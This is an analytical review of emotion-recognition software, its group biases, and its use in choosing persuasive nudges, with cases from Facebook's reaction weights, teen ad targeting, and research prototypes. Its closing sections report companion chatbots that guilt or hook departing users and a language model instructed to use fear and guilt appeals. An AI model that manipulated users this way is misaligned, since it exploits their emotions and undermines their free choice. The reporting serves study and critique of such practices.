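Emotion-sensing systems misread some groups more than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion software on tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, the researchers relied on the judgement of African American annotators who speak the dialect. Among tweets in which annotators found no anger, a popular model called SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those rich in the dialect. This was partly because swearing influenced the software much more than it influenced speakers of the dialect. The study had only three such annotators and 875 labelled tweets, so the exact rates are uncertain, but other models also wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect.

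Khan and Stinson (2025) found a related pattern in faces. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, they ran two leading models on photographs of people from seven racial groups and examined the faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness. Among these faces, 23% of the White people were smiling, compared with 33% of the Black people and 38% of the Southeast Asian people. A smile does not prove that someone is happy, as the judo fighters show, so these percentages are not simple error rates. The difference between groups is stronger evidence of bias, though it could also arise if some groups smiled more often across all the photographs.

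Some of the unevenness probably starts with the training data. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, examined 26 datasets recorded in laboratories, which included 1,121 people in total. The average age, where reported, was nearly always between 20 and 30, and few of the people were Black or Latino. Image datasets collected from the web are far larger but bring in stereotypes. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that men were over-represented among the angry faces in one very large image collection and women among the happy ones. The patterns for race were weaker and varied with the software used to label the faces.

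### How well current models do

Accuracy scores on standard collections of photographs look respectable. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, combined five neural networks and reached 86% on a set of faces with eight possible labels. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label ten annotators chose most often. Khan and Stinson list leading models that scored 89% on one well-known collection and 66% on another.

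Both of those collections are supposed to show natural expressions, but when Khan and Stinson inspected samples, they judged 35% of the images in the first and 47% in the second to be posed, for instance because they were stock photographs or film stills. People posing an emotion make the textbook face much more often than people feeling one, so a high score on such pictures is weak evidence of how well software would read tired commuters at a ticket barrier. Lighting and angle also affect accuracy. Barrett and colleagues report that software for detecting facial movements, an easier task than detecting emotions, agreed with experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit frontal poses, but less than 83% of the time on everyday images in a 2017 contest.

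Newer models also struggle when conditions are poor. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven multimodal models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, on examples with some signals missing or damaged. None reached 50 on a 100-point measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms, and the smallest model scored about 26. Several were small, cheap models, and the strongest models available in late 2026 would probably do better. But a company would use cheap models to process millions of faces or messages, and turned heads and noisy platforms are common.

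Emotions are easier to identify in text when people name them. Inoshita and colleagues found that language models matched human readers fairly well on gratitude and love, but poorly on emotions that depend on context. Three of the four models also overestimated hostility, choosing "disapproval" between 16 and 27 percentage points more often than people did and "neutral" at least 12 points less often. A campaign that used these models to sort comments on the clinic tax might conclude that the town was angrier than it was.

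Published scores on the same test may not be comparable if different models marked the answers. *MER-R1* (2026) describes a test called MME-Emotion, which has separate tasks for laboratory, everyday and noisy recordings and uses a separate language model to mark the answers. The original marking model was no longer available to the *MER-R1* researchers, so they used a different one.

### Does confidence show that the software is right?

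Emotion software usually gives a confidence score with each estimate, such as "angry, 95%". Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that it is a mistake to take this score to mean that the person is almost certainly angry, as a buyer may well do, and that no improvement in the software can make that reading correct.

In this argument, the meaning of an expression is the way a whole population of annotators would divide over it, given fixed instructions. Suppose that half of all people would call a certain face angry and half would call it tired. One measure of ambiguity that Inoshita uses is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which here is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a developer hires only two annotators, they will agree half the time, giving a measured ambiguity of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the face looks less ambiguous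 than it is. With ten annotators the average rises to 0.45. Hiring more people brings it closer to 0.5 but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because people do see the face differently. If the software then reports "angry, 95%", it has picked one side of an even split, and its high confidence is not evidence that people agree.

That much seems right. Inoshita also claims that the ambiguity of a single case cannot be recovered, but the argument does not fully support this. Disagreement can be measured even if it never disappears. A thousand annotators would be enough to estimate the even split quite precisely, and software could then report "half angry, half tired". The obstacle is that datasets typically have three to ten votes per item and sometimes more than twenty labels. This is a serious practical limit, but paying for more annotations could ease it.

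Inoshita also holds that a model's confidence and the ambiguity of a case are independent in principle. In practice they are connected, at least for faces. Inoshita and Ueno found a correlation of 0.66 between their model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cases identically. For text, Inoshita and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 with four general-purpose language models, and 0.47 with a smaller model trained on the same kind of comments. A model's uncertainty can therefore be a useful warning that people would disagree about a case, though a weak one for text. Inoshita leaves for future work the question of how often software is highly confident about a face or comment that divides people.

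The argument also concerns only observers. Ten strangers may split evenly over whether Maria sounds frightened, while Maria has no doubt that she is. Their disagreement shows what her voice conveys to strangers. Inoshita needs a further premise, about people's access to their own circumstances, to conclude that they should have the last word on their own emotions.

If developers train on self-reports instead of annotators' labels, each recording has a single label, from the person concerned, so the argument about split votes no longer applies in its original form. A similar problem remains, because two people may sound identical and report different feelings. More recordings of the same kind will not distinguish them, but extra information might, such as what each had just been told about the clinic. The software's confidence now concerns the right thing, which is what the speaker would report.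 If the software is well calibrated, "anxious, 90%" means that nine in ten people with such recordings would say they were anxious, though Maria could be the one who would not.

So far, training models on self-reports has not been an easy fix. El-Tawil and colleagues gave their models extra training on the actors' self-reports and tested them again on the unscripted monologues. The best score for arousal was only 0.13, and the sound-based model's score for valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04. But the extra data came from acted conversations, so a large collection of honest everyday reports might still do better.

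Inoshita's argument does not apply to training on behaviour. There is a record of whether Maria signed the petition after hearing a warning, so software can learn to predict signatures from voices without anyone deciding what she felt. The argument would apply only if somebody then relabelled the prediction as "fear". It limits what a company can truthfully claim to know about people's feelings, but does not establish how well the company can predict or influence what they do.

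### One passenger and a whole crowd

Even if anger were a plain fact and software detected it quite well, most of the people the software flagged might not be angry. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 passengers pass through a station in a day and 2% of them, or 2,000, are angry. The detector correctly flags 80% of the angry passengers, which is 1,600, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 98,000, which is 9,800. Only 14% of the 11,400 people it flags are angry. False alarms outnumber correct detections because far more passengers are calm than angry.

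The same detector may still be good at showing that the crowd has changed, because its errors add a roughly constant amount to the total each day. Suppose the share of angry passengers doubles to 4% on the day of a rail strike. The detector now correctly flags 3,200 angry passengers and wrongly flags 9,600 others, so the total rises from 11,400 to 12,800. With this many passengers, chance alone would seldom move the total by more than two or three hundred, so the extra 1,400 flags clearly indicate a change, even though three-quarters of the people flagged are not angry.

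This works only while the error rates stay constant. If dimmer winter lighting raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 11.4%, the total would rise by the same 1,400 even if no more passengers were angry. Comparing different crowds is even riskier. Dorn and colleagues found that software detected more anger in Los Angeles neighbourhoods where more African Americans lived. Software that misreads the dialect would be expected to produce this result whatever the residents felt. Averaging over thousands of tweets removes random errors but not errors that always go in the same direction. Inoshita treats emotion software as a legitimate way to measure populations, which is fair for tracking one crowd over time under steady conditions, but not for ranking neighbourhoods by anger.

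Institutions often act on individuals anyway. If station staff questioned everyone the detector flagged, they would question 9,800 people who were calm when the camera filmed them, about six in every seven of those flagged. The questioning would make some of them angry, which would make the detector look more accurate than it was. Human readings of faces already have similar effects. Barrett and colleagues cite research showing that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences, and that a face whose structure resembles a scowl is more likely to look untrustworthy. A defendant with such a face can receive a harsher sentence without having felt any anger.

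## How an emotion estimate is used to choose a nudge

At Willesden Green, a station supervisor decided how to respond to each alert. An advertising system makes such decisions too quickly for anyone to review each one, so its designers need a rule that turns a score such as "anxious, 0.7" into a message and a time to send it. One common rule is the contextual bandit.

### A program that learns which message works

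The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines wants to find the one that pays best without losing too much on the others. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets a clue before each pull, and the best machine may depend on the clue.

In Maria's case, the clue is whatever the program knows about her. The program picks an option, observes her response and updates its forecasts for next time. It picks according to this formula:

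a* = argmaxₐ E[r | x, a]

Here x is the context, meaning all the information the program has about Maria at that moment, and a is an action it could take. The reward, r, is a number the designer assigns to each response, such as 1 for a signature and 0 for none. E[r | x, a] is the average reward the program predicts if it takes action a with someone in context x, and "argmax" means "choose the action that makes this largest". If the program predicts that 4% of people like Maria will sign after the warning and 2% after the message about household costs, it sends the warning.

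The program gets data only on the messages it sends. If the warning happens to fail with the first thirty people, a program that always sends the message with the best results so far might never try it again. Designers therefore make it keep trying other messages, for instance by choosing at random one time in twenty. With enough of these random choices, a company can also work out how well it would have done without the emotion estimate. That comparison is needed to show that sensing makes a difference, but outsiders rarely see the records.

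The emotion estimate is one item in x, alongside Maria's age, her town and what she clicked on yesterday. It can affect several features of the action, including whether the message is framed around cost or closure and whether its tone is gentle or urgent. The program might also wait until late evening, or send a text message instead of a video. It might send nothing, because an irritated voter could block the campaign's number.

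If r counts only signatures, sending a message can never earn less reward than sending nothing, so the program will keep sending messages. To make it hold back, the designer has to assign a negative reward, say −5, when a recipient blocks the number. Some systems plan over many contacts and could learn to change what people want, but a bandit makes each decision separately.

### When knowing the mood pays

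An invented example shows how accurate the sensing has to be. Half of a campaign's audience is calm and half is anxious. The campaign has two messages, and the table gives the share of people who would sign the petition after seeing each.

| | Calm half | Anxious half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Message B | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |

A campaign that knows nothing about anyone's mood should send B to everybody, and 3.0% will sign. If it could sense mood perfectly, it would send A to calm people and B to anxious people, and 3.5% would sign.

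Suppose the software is right 70% of the time for both groups. Of the calm people, 70% get A and 30% get B by mistake, so 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7% of them sign. Of the anxious people, 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4% sign. The average is 3.05%. In an audience of 10,000, perfect sensing brings in 50 more signatures than sending B to everyone, while 70% accuracy brings in five more.

At accuracy p, 2 + 1.5p per cent of people sign. This equals 3% when p is two-thirds, so below that level the campaign would do better to ignore the software and send everyone B. At 60% accuracy, for example, only 2.9% sign. Switching everyone from A to B gains 50 signatures per 10,000 people, and perfect sensing would then add another 50. An ordinary test of the two messages is enough to show that B works better.

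The break-even point depends on how much of the audience is anxious. If only one person in ten is anxious, A becomes the better message to send to everyone, at 2.9%, and the software has to be right about 82% of the time to beat that. Perfect sensing would reach only 3.1%. If the same message works best on both groups, sensing adds nothing, however accurate it is.

A bandit has some protection against bad sensing because it learns how people labelled "calm" respond, whatever they really feel. At 60% accuracy, four in ten of those people are anxious, and B does better than A among everyone labelled "calm", by 2.8% to 2.6%. The bandit will eventually send B to everyone, and the label will no longer affect which nudge people get.

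This can take a long time, however. At 70% accuracy, A beats B among people labelled calm by only 2.7% to 2.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard of statistical significance, the campaign would have to show each message to about 400,000 people with that label. With perfect sensing, the gap is one percentage point, and about 4,000 people per message would be enough. Maria's town doesn't have the 800,000 calm-labelled residents needed to test both messages at 70% accuracy. A large platform has enough users and can pool responses across many campaigns, so weak emotion estimates are more useful to a platform than to a local campaign.

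### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's news feed is a well-documented example of a system that used emotional signals to choose what people see. Emotion entered this system mainly through the reward. Facebook's software predicted how likely each user was to like, react to or comment on a post, and combined these predictions into a single score that set the post's place in that user's feed. Facebook employees chose how much each kind of response counted.

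Merrill and Oremus (2021) made the weights public in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* article that described internal Facebook documents. When Facebook introduced the reaction buttons in February 2016, each reaction counted as one like, according to Fortune (2016). From 2017, each counted as five. Facebook was worried that people were posting and talking less, and reasoned that someone who picks an emoji feels more than someone who taps Like. In public, it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

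Two invented posts show the effect. Of every 100 people who see a photo of the clinic's nurses, 10 would click Like. Of every 100 who see a furious post about the clinic tax, 4 would click Like and 4 would choose Angry. Counting only these reactions, the posts' scores would have changed as follows.

| Period | Weight of Angry (Like = 1) | Nurses' photo | Furious post |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February 2016 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
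| From 2017 | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The software only had to predict who would press the Angry button, not detect whether they were already angry. The high weight given to that reaction then made provoking them worthwhile. Their reason for pressing it did not matter. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged users to choose Angry to show that they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show them more of the same. Advertisers saw early on that reactions could be useful for targeting. In 2016 an advertising executive told Fortune that if he were in Hillary Clinton's place, he would be "thrilled to target people who can't stand Trump".

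By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Company researchers also wrote that year that political figures were "weaponizing" the reaction. Employees repeatedly proposed cutting its weight, and managers refused more than once before the changes of 2020. But one employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might need posts that make people angry.

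Limiting the spread of harmful posts was also hard. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, but scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion and would stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

Reason (2021) objected that the coverage ignored Love reactions. Users clicked Love about 11 billion times a week and Angry 429 million times, and both reactions carried the same weight, so Facebook was boosting affection about 25 times as much as anger. This is a fair correction to the idea that the feed was driven by anger, but it does not settle what happened to political posts. Birthdays and babies dominate the totals for the whole platform, while a post about a tax is ranked partly by the reactions it receives.

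The better evidence comes from after Facebook cut the weight of Angry to zero. Merrill and Oremus report that the company's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook changed other signals in the same round, including raising Love and Sad to two likes each, so those changes may explain some of the improvement. The result covers only what people saw, so it doesn't establish whether they became less angry or voted differently.

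### Teenagers' moods and the timing of ads

The leaked document about teenagers concerned the context, x, particularly the timing of advertisements. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a 23-page Facebook document that covered users as young as 14 and "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017), the data came from more than six million young people. TechSpot's *Facebook denies targeting people based on their emotional state* says the document covered Australia and New Zealand and traced moods through the week, with teenagers building confidence in the first few days and wanting to "broadcast achievements" at the weekend.

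Facebook called the story misleading. Its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, says that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". Facebook said that a researcher in Australia had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had not gone through the company's review process.

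Even if all of that is true, an advertiser can still use a weekly pattern. A company selling gym memberships could schedule its ads for Monday without estimating any particular teenager's mood, because x would need to contain only an age group and a day of the week.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, described much more individual targeting in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She said that Facebook could identify when 13-to-17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure and shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, the company treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. A bandit could learn to do this from deletions and purchases alone, without labelling anyone as insecure. In later written answers, she called emotional targeting "widespread throughout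 my years at Meta" and said that it drew on posts, photos, private conversations and data bought from brokers (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*).

It is harder to say how far to believe this account. Wynn-Williams spoke under oath and had worked closely with the company's leaders, but she worked in policy, not advertising. In her written answers, she cites a 2016 guide for marketers on how to "tap into emotions" and a patent application on inferring personality from users' messages, but neither shows an advertiser picking out unhappy teenagers. Meta dismissed her memoir as a "mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about its executives.

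Her strongest support comes from messages between Facebook employees that Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted in a letter to Zuckerberg. As staff discussed how to answer The Australian, Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether they really could not confirm that the company did not target people by insecurity or feelings. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The exchange shows only that they could not rule the practice out, but even that is hard to reconcile with the flat denial Facebook published, which Grassley says appears misleading. None of this shows how well such ads worked. To measure that, an advertiser would have to compare sales to teenagers reached in a low mood with sales to similar teenagers reached at other times.

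### A prototype that watches the user's face

One research prototype shows the whole loop more clearly than any commercial product because its designers published each step. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a web dashboard that encourages people to save electricity at home. The dashboard records clicks, hesitation, the time of day and which appliances the user has switched on. Its software also analyses the user's face through a camera and assigns probabilities to Ekman's six emotions and a neutral state.

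A language model, rather than a bandit's formula, chooses the nudge. It estimates from these signals whether the user is thinking intuitively or analytically, how ready they are to change their habits and how much attention they have to spare. It then selects one of 23 types of nudge, writes the message and adjusts the text size and screen colours. Users can give a thumbs up or down, which influences later choices. The program does not calculate an expected reward for each option, so the quality of its choices depends on the model's general ability to match nudges to users.

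Santilli and colleagues tested the dashboard with 15 people for 20 to 30 minutes each. The program chose the same type of nudge, a prompt at the right moment, for eight of them. Participants gave the nudge an average of 4.7 out of 5 when asked whether it was "helpful and appropriate for my current situation".

The model profiled each user from face readings, clicks and hesitation times. The face readings also provided a happiness score before and after the nudge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.00017 to 0.0005, and all 15 participants' scores increased. Although the average roughly tripled, the software still rated the participants as almost certainly not looking happy.

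Santilli and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that people welcomed the nudges and did not feel manipulated, but the trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no control group, as the paper acknowledges, so the novelty of the dashboard could have produced the same tiny change. A person can also feel pleased by a message that is manipulating them. The trial did not compare the program with a version that lacked the camera, or measure whether anyone used less electricity afterwards. It does show that a small team can now build the complete loop from a language model and free face-reading software.

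The design includes a separate ethics module that checks every nudge before the user sees it. Two of the 13 software architects who reviewed the plans praised this separation. In the working prototype, however, the module consists of instructions added to the language model's prompts, so the same model that writes the nudges also has to apply the ethical limits.

The happiness score was only a measurement here, but a designer could make it the reward, and the program would then choose whatever changed the user's mood most. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) describes an experimental system of roughly this kind, which read people's brain activity and played music to change their state, for example from excited to calm. It also notes that systems based on brain signals did not yet work smoothly in most everyday settings. A campaign wants signatures, but it could use mood to get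 them by frightening Maria and asking her to sign once she sounded frightened enough.

### How much an ordinary nudge achieves

Choosing the right nudge for each person has limited benefit if nudges in general have little effect. The most cited estimate comes from Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, who in 2022 pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Here d is the difference in average outcome between the nudged group and the others, divided by the spread of the outcome. If 17.5% of people would do something without a nudge, an effect of 0.43 would raise that to about 32%.

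*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, soon challenged this figure. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a nudge that worked than one that failed, so an average of published results comes out too high. To correct for this, the paper reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several ways of estimating how many failures are missing, giving most weight to those that fit the data best. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when the analysis kept only the most precise result from each study. An effect of 0.04 would raise 17.5% to between 18% and 19%.

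The correction most reduced the average effect of nudges that present information, the kind most like a campaign message. Their average effect fell from 0.25 to zero. Nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as by making one option the default, still had an average effect of 0.12, though with a wide margin of error. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, a second team, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), also disputed the original interpretation of the data.

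The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, so that they could include failed trials instead of relying on a statistical correction. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* summarises their finding that nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and to academic studies that were too small.

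More recently, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues combined 269 meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour, including financial incentives as well as nudges, and found an average effect of 0.17. Correcting for publication bias reduced this to 0.063, according to the abstract in New Economics Papers (2025).

Some critics think these averages are close to useless. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) complain that such reviews mix results that cannot sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the example of the largest effect in the Mertens data, d = 3.08, which came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. So many customers finished their main course that the amounts eaten hardly varied, which inflated d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

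Replication Index also argues that an average near zero can hide many nudges that work. In the model used by Maier and colleagues, true effects vary widely around the average, and those above zero average 0.26. Because the model assumes a symmetrical spread, it implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that most of the evidence for this is unpublished. Perhaps most nudges instead do almost nothing and a few do a lot, which would produce much the same published data. Maier and colleagues also say that some nudges may be effective. The dispute has little bearing on the nudge-unit trials, and their figure of 1.4 points is the more useful guide for a government or campaign planning a nudge.

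### Does personalising a nudge help?

Emotion sensing helps a campaign choose a nudge only if different nudges work on people in different moods, as messages A and B do in the invented example. If the same nudges work best on nearly everyone, the campaign can test a dozen, keep the best and send it to the whole town. The meta-analyses cannot show which is the case, because the wide variation between studies is compatible with both.

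Theorists have often assumed the stronger possibility. In *Data management for platform-mediated public services*, Rychwalska, Goodell and Roszczynska-Kurasinska (2019) argue that linked records would let governments fit cues to each citizen's vulnerabilities, making an informed choice less likely. They do not measure how much better the tailored cues would work.

Some experiments support tailoring. In 2020 the psychologist Eyal Peer and colleagues reported two large online studies that matched nudges towards stronger passwords to each person's decision-making style. The matched nudges were up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. But decision-making style is a lasting trait that a questionnaire can measure, whereas software has to guess a mood from a voice or a face, and the mood may pass within minutes. People also resist choosing a password less than changing their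 mind about a tax, so trials of political microtargeting are a better guide to campaigns.

What people already want may be more useful to know than their mood. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that how easily a nudge influences people depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are deciding quickly or carefully or have been told about the nudge. If that holds in politics, a reminder of the polling date should work on Maria if she already means to vote, and a warning timed to her anxiety should have less effect if she has firmly decided to support the tax. The campaign would predict either response better by asking her what she thinks of the clinic than by analysing how she sounds.

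## Whether emotional steering works on individuals, and when it is manipulation

Suppose the campaign against the clinic tax correctly estimates that Maria is anxious and therefore sends its warning late at night. Experiments can test whether the timing makes her more likely to sign. Whether the campaign has manipulated her is a separate question, because whether a message works does not determine whether it is manipulative.

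### Tests for manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a widely used test of manipulation in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019). As Bakir and colleagues describe it, manipulators use hidden means to subvert another person's power to decide, exploiting weaknesses in how that person thinks or feels. The late-night warning fits this description. Maria doesn't know why it arrived when it did, and the campaign chose the hour because she would be easier to frighten then.

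The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose account Akbulut and colleagues draw on, focuses on the "faulty mental state" that manipulation leaves a person in. An example would be fearing the loss of treatment far more than the facts justify.

A message can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the campaign printed "You are seeing this because you sounded anxious" above its warning, it would hide very little, but Maria might still become more frightened than she should be. If it secretly waited until she was anxious to send her a calm and accurate account of the clinic's finances, it would hide its method without distorting her view of the clinic.

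Another philosopher, Michael Klenk, holds that manipulation doesn't require a deliberate scheme and that carelessness is enough. This matters for a program that picks messages by expected reward, because it has no intentions of its own. Farina adopts Klenk's view in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* and gives the example of someone who spreads claims on social media without caring whether they are true. By the same reasoning, a campaign could manipulate Maria by setting its software to collect signatures and never asking how the software gets them.

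Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide freely, and in their view even a failed attempt causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. If Maria ignores the midnight warning, the campaign has done process harm but no outcome harm.

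Outcome harm is hard to apply to politics. An experimenter can invent a product that is plainly a bad buy, but the town is arguing about whether a vote against the tax would be bad for Maria. Researchers can measure how far a political message moved people's views, but they can't easily label that movement as harm.

### Emotion as part of judgement

Speakers have long tried to influence their audience's feelings. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* explains how to make listeners angry or afraid. Sound judgement also needs some emotion, as Picard argued. If the clinic really might close, some fear helps Maria take the danger seriously, and a campaign that frightens her with true facts may improve her judgement.

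The usual reply is that the problem is covertly exploiting a momentary state, rather than stirring emotion in general. When a politician frightens a crowd in the town square, everyone can see what is happening and an opponent can answer. Maria can't see that her voice prompted the midnight warning, and the campaign is counting on a mood that may have passed by breakfast. One rough check is whether the warning would still move her in the morning. If it would, she probably has a reason to worry that she would still accept after thinking it over.

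Acting on someone's passing mood is not wrong in itself. A friend who puts off a difficult conversation because Maria is upset is also acting on her mood, but for her sake.

Farina accepts that emotion belongs in judgement and argues that this makes emotion-reading software more of a threat. Farina holds that people act autonomously when they can check their motives against their own values and desires, and that emotion plays a part in the checking. Farina draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, for whom a moral judgement is a feeling that reasoning justifies afterwards, and on the philosopher Christine Tappolet, whose milder view is that emotions help people perceive what they value. On either view, anyone who can control a person's emotions can interfere with that person's deliberation, and therefore with their autonomy. Software that could recognise emotions, trigger them and predict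 what people do next would give its owners that control.

The usual complaint about emotion sensing is that it makes errors, which Farina calls cases of "knowing too little". Better technology might fix these errors, but only by creating cases of "knowing too much". In Farina's example, a recommender system has learned how a particular user behaves when angry. It recommends an article that will anger them, then prompts them to sign a petition. If the software often misclassified calm as anger, many of these attempts would fail.

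Farina concludes only that this kind of manipulation is possible "in some cases for some agents". How often it happens is an empirical question. Farina's standard is also broad. The example counts as manipulation because the user doesn't know why the system recommended the article, but few people know why any feed shows them anything. Accuracy may matter less than the argument suggests, since a bandit algorithm can learn from signatures alone. An accurate reading can also help people, and Farina doesn't object to software that warns users about emotions they struggle to control.

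### Changing the mood of a news feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. For some users, software left out a share of the friends' posts that contained positive words. For others, it left out posts with negative words, and comparison groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results and concluded that emotions can spread between people who never meet face to face.

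People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest effect was about d = 0.02, or roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. Someone given the word counts of one person from each group would correctly guess which one had the gloomier feed about 50.6% of the time. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that on a platform of Facebook's size, even tiny effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

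Word counts are an imperfect measure of feeling, because someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep a cheerful remark to themselves out of tact. The experiment also did not use people's moods to decide what to show them. Software scored the emotion in friends' posts, but Facebook assigned users to groups at random. The experiment therefore tested whether a platform can shift how people express themselves, not whether knowing their mood makes them easier to steer.

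Only a platform can repeat such an experiment at full scale, and the closest evidence from elsewhere is observational. In one week of September 2014, Twitter users' posts tended to match the emotion in posts they had recently seen, and positive emotion spread more readily than negative. But nobody varied what these users saw, so the match could also have arisen because friends often react to the same news.

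The experiment is now better known for the ethical objections to it than for its findings. According to *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected that users had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test for manipulation, the experiment was certainly covert, but it's less clear that it exploited anyone's weakness. Even if it wasn't manipulation, experimenting on people without asking them could be wrong.

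### Messages aimed at an emotion

A well-timed message aimed at one person can have a much larger effect than a slightly gloomier feed, at least on small decisions. The clearest case comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye.

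They sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, each after a short chat in which GPT-4o played the user. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon or said that it would suffer, and in others it described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, sent no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so its owners may have less to gain from longer chats.

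De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. After a friendly goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Needier replies had a smaller effect. For example, people stayed for 42 seconds when the chatbot said it existed only for them and begged them to stay.

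Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. People didn't stay for enjoyment. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hook were no more likely to expect to enjoy continuing than those who received a plain goodbye. The hook also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the chatbot didn't need to build a relationship first. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave.

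The participants were paid and said goodbye on instruction, and they gave up about a minute and a half. Ordinary turn-taking may explain part of the difference, because "one more thing", unlike "take care", invites an answer. The chatbot responded to a goodbye with a message that targeted an emotion, but it did not sense any emotion. This still exploits a sensitive moment, which software can detect from a single word.

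Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative language in a much larger study, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers either told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, or gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, and found them in 30.3% of the model's replies with instructions to manipulate and 8.8% without.

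The version ordered to manipulate used more than three times as many manipulative cues as the other but gained very little from them. On policy, both versions changed people's beliefs and willingness to act more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The orders to manipulate helped in a few cases, such as getting people to switch their preference from one supplement to another. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more. Counting a model's manipulative phrases is therefore a fair way to measure process harm but a poor way to tell whether the model changes minds.

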